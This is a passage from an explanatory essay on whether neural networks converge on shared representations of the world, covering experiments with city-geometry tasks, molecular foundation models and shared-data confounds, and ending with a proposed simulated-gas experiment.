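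These results are less damaging to the natural abstraction hypothesis than to the Platonic one. Wentworth's hypothesis concerns coarse summaries. It predicts that two minds will both have a concept of a car, which is roughly what the tests found, but it doesn't require them to agree about which cars most resemble each other.

These scores compare how networks arrange information, though, whereas the natural latent conditions concern what information a summary contains. Two networks could contain the same fact in very different forms. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks trained on digits in different orders became almost equally accurate, at about 98.7% in one version of the experiment. Their internal representations stayed different, and in the main experiment a run five times as long did not remove the difference. This shows that networks can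 match in behaviour without matching in representation, but it doesn't show that they lacked a common concept of a seven.

High similarity scores can also be misleading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights were more similar to one another than trained ones were, which suggests the similarity came from their shared architecture. Among trained models, agreement was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. These comparisons also lack a settled standard, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that studies with different criteria reach conflicting conclusions about the same models.

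### Seven tasks in one world

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses a structured world, which the pixel game lacked, made up of the positions of 5,075 real cities. The networks never received the positions. They received only code numbers for the cities and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines joining cities cross.

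Networks trained on only one kind of question arranged the cities in very different ways. Questions about distance produced thread-like shapes, questions about angles produced a surface, and questions about compass directions produced scattered clusters. In most cases, a linear calculation could still recover the map from the network's activations, so the choice of question changed the form of the representation more than it removed information.

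Training on two or three kinds of question made the networks much more alike, even when they were trained on entirely different kinds. On a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and overall size, the average similarity levelled off at about 0.85. This supports Wentworth's claim that broader goals push agents towards the same summaries. But all the networks had the same architecture, and every question depended on the same two coordinates per city. In the physical world, agents with broad goals might depend on different features from one another.

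Park also tested whether a network could learn something new and use it generally, as Wentworth expects of capable agents. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and taught them to a network that had already mastered all seven kinds of question. After lessons about angles, the network could use the invented cities for the other questions too, but after lessons about distances, it could use them only for distances. Broad training therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will fit new facts into the summary it already has.

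### Models of molecules and materials

People photograph and caption things of roughly their own size. Studying models of much smaller things can show whether convergence extends beyond that scale. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some received a molecule as a string of letters, while others received the three-dimensional position of every atom.

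The models' representations were substantially similar even when their inputs had different formats. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the best model. The representations were also compact, varying along only about five independent directions for a set of small molecules and about ten for a more diverse set of materials. These results give some support to the claim that physical systems have short summaries, at a scale where human vision and everyday language are little help.

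But the agreement depended heavily on the models' training data, more than on their architecture. One model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all of those trained on materials, including one with almost the same architecture. On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that these models don't yet represent truly universal structure. Two models can therefore be similar because both have found a good summary or because both have missed the same details.

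### Separating the world from the data

Models trained on overlapping data might agree because the world has a natural summary or because the people who produced the data all used the same summary. Photographers choose what to put in the frame, and writers use the categories of their language. Even the molecular models learned largely from collections that scientists chose and simulated using human theories.

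Shared data can make agreement between networks much weaker evidence for the first explanation. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. If networks with shared data would agree 90% of the time under the first explanation and 80% under the second, finding that they agree raises the probability of the first only from 50% to 53%. If the networks had no sources in common, the second explanation might predict agreement only 10% of the time, and the same finding would raise the probability of the first to 90%.

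Comparing vision models with language models helps a little, because they learn from different kinds of data. But people wrote the captions for the pictures, often on the same websites that the language models' text came from. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) relies partly on such comparisons, and acknowledges that complete independence is unattainable for today's largest models. It calls separating shared data from shared structure in the world "an open question".

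One way to separate them would be to vary the world and the source of the data independently in a simulation. Suppose an experimenter simulates a gas in two spherical containers, one smooth and one rough. In the smooth container, the gas keeps rotating indefinitely, so its rotation speed helps predict its distant future. In the rough one, friction with the wall soon stops the rotation.

Some networks receive readings from pressure gauges around the wall, where a rotating gas exerts more pressure near its equator. Others receive readings from beams that measure how fast atoms move along certain lines. No two networks learn from the same run of the simulation, and each predicts its own sensors' readings at a time long after any rotation in the rough container would have stopped. The experimenter then checks whether each network's summary includes the rotation speed, and whether one network's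 summary can be calculated from another's.

| Networks compared | If the world determines the summary | If the data source determines the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Same container, different sensors | They agree about whether to track rotation | They disagree |
| Different containers, same sensors | They disagree | They agree |

Testing untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from architecture alone. Giving some networks a different task, such as controlling a heater, would show whether goals change the result. A clear success would establish convergence for rotation in a gas, where physicists already know the right answer. Testing convergence for concepts like trees would take a much richer simulated world, and its designers would have to avoid building their own idea of a tree into it.
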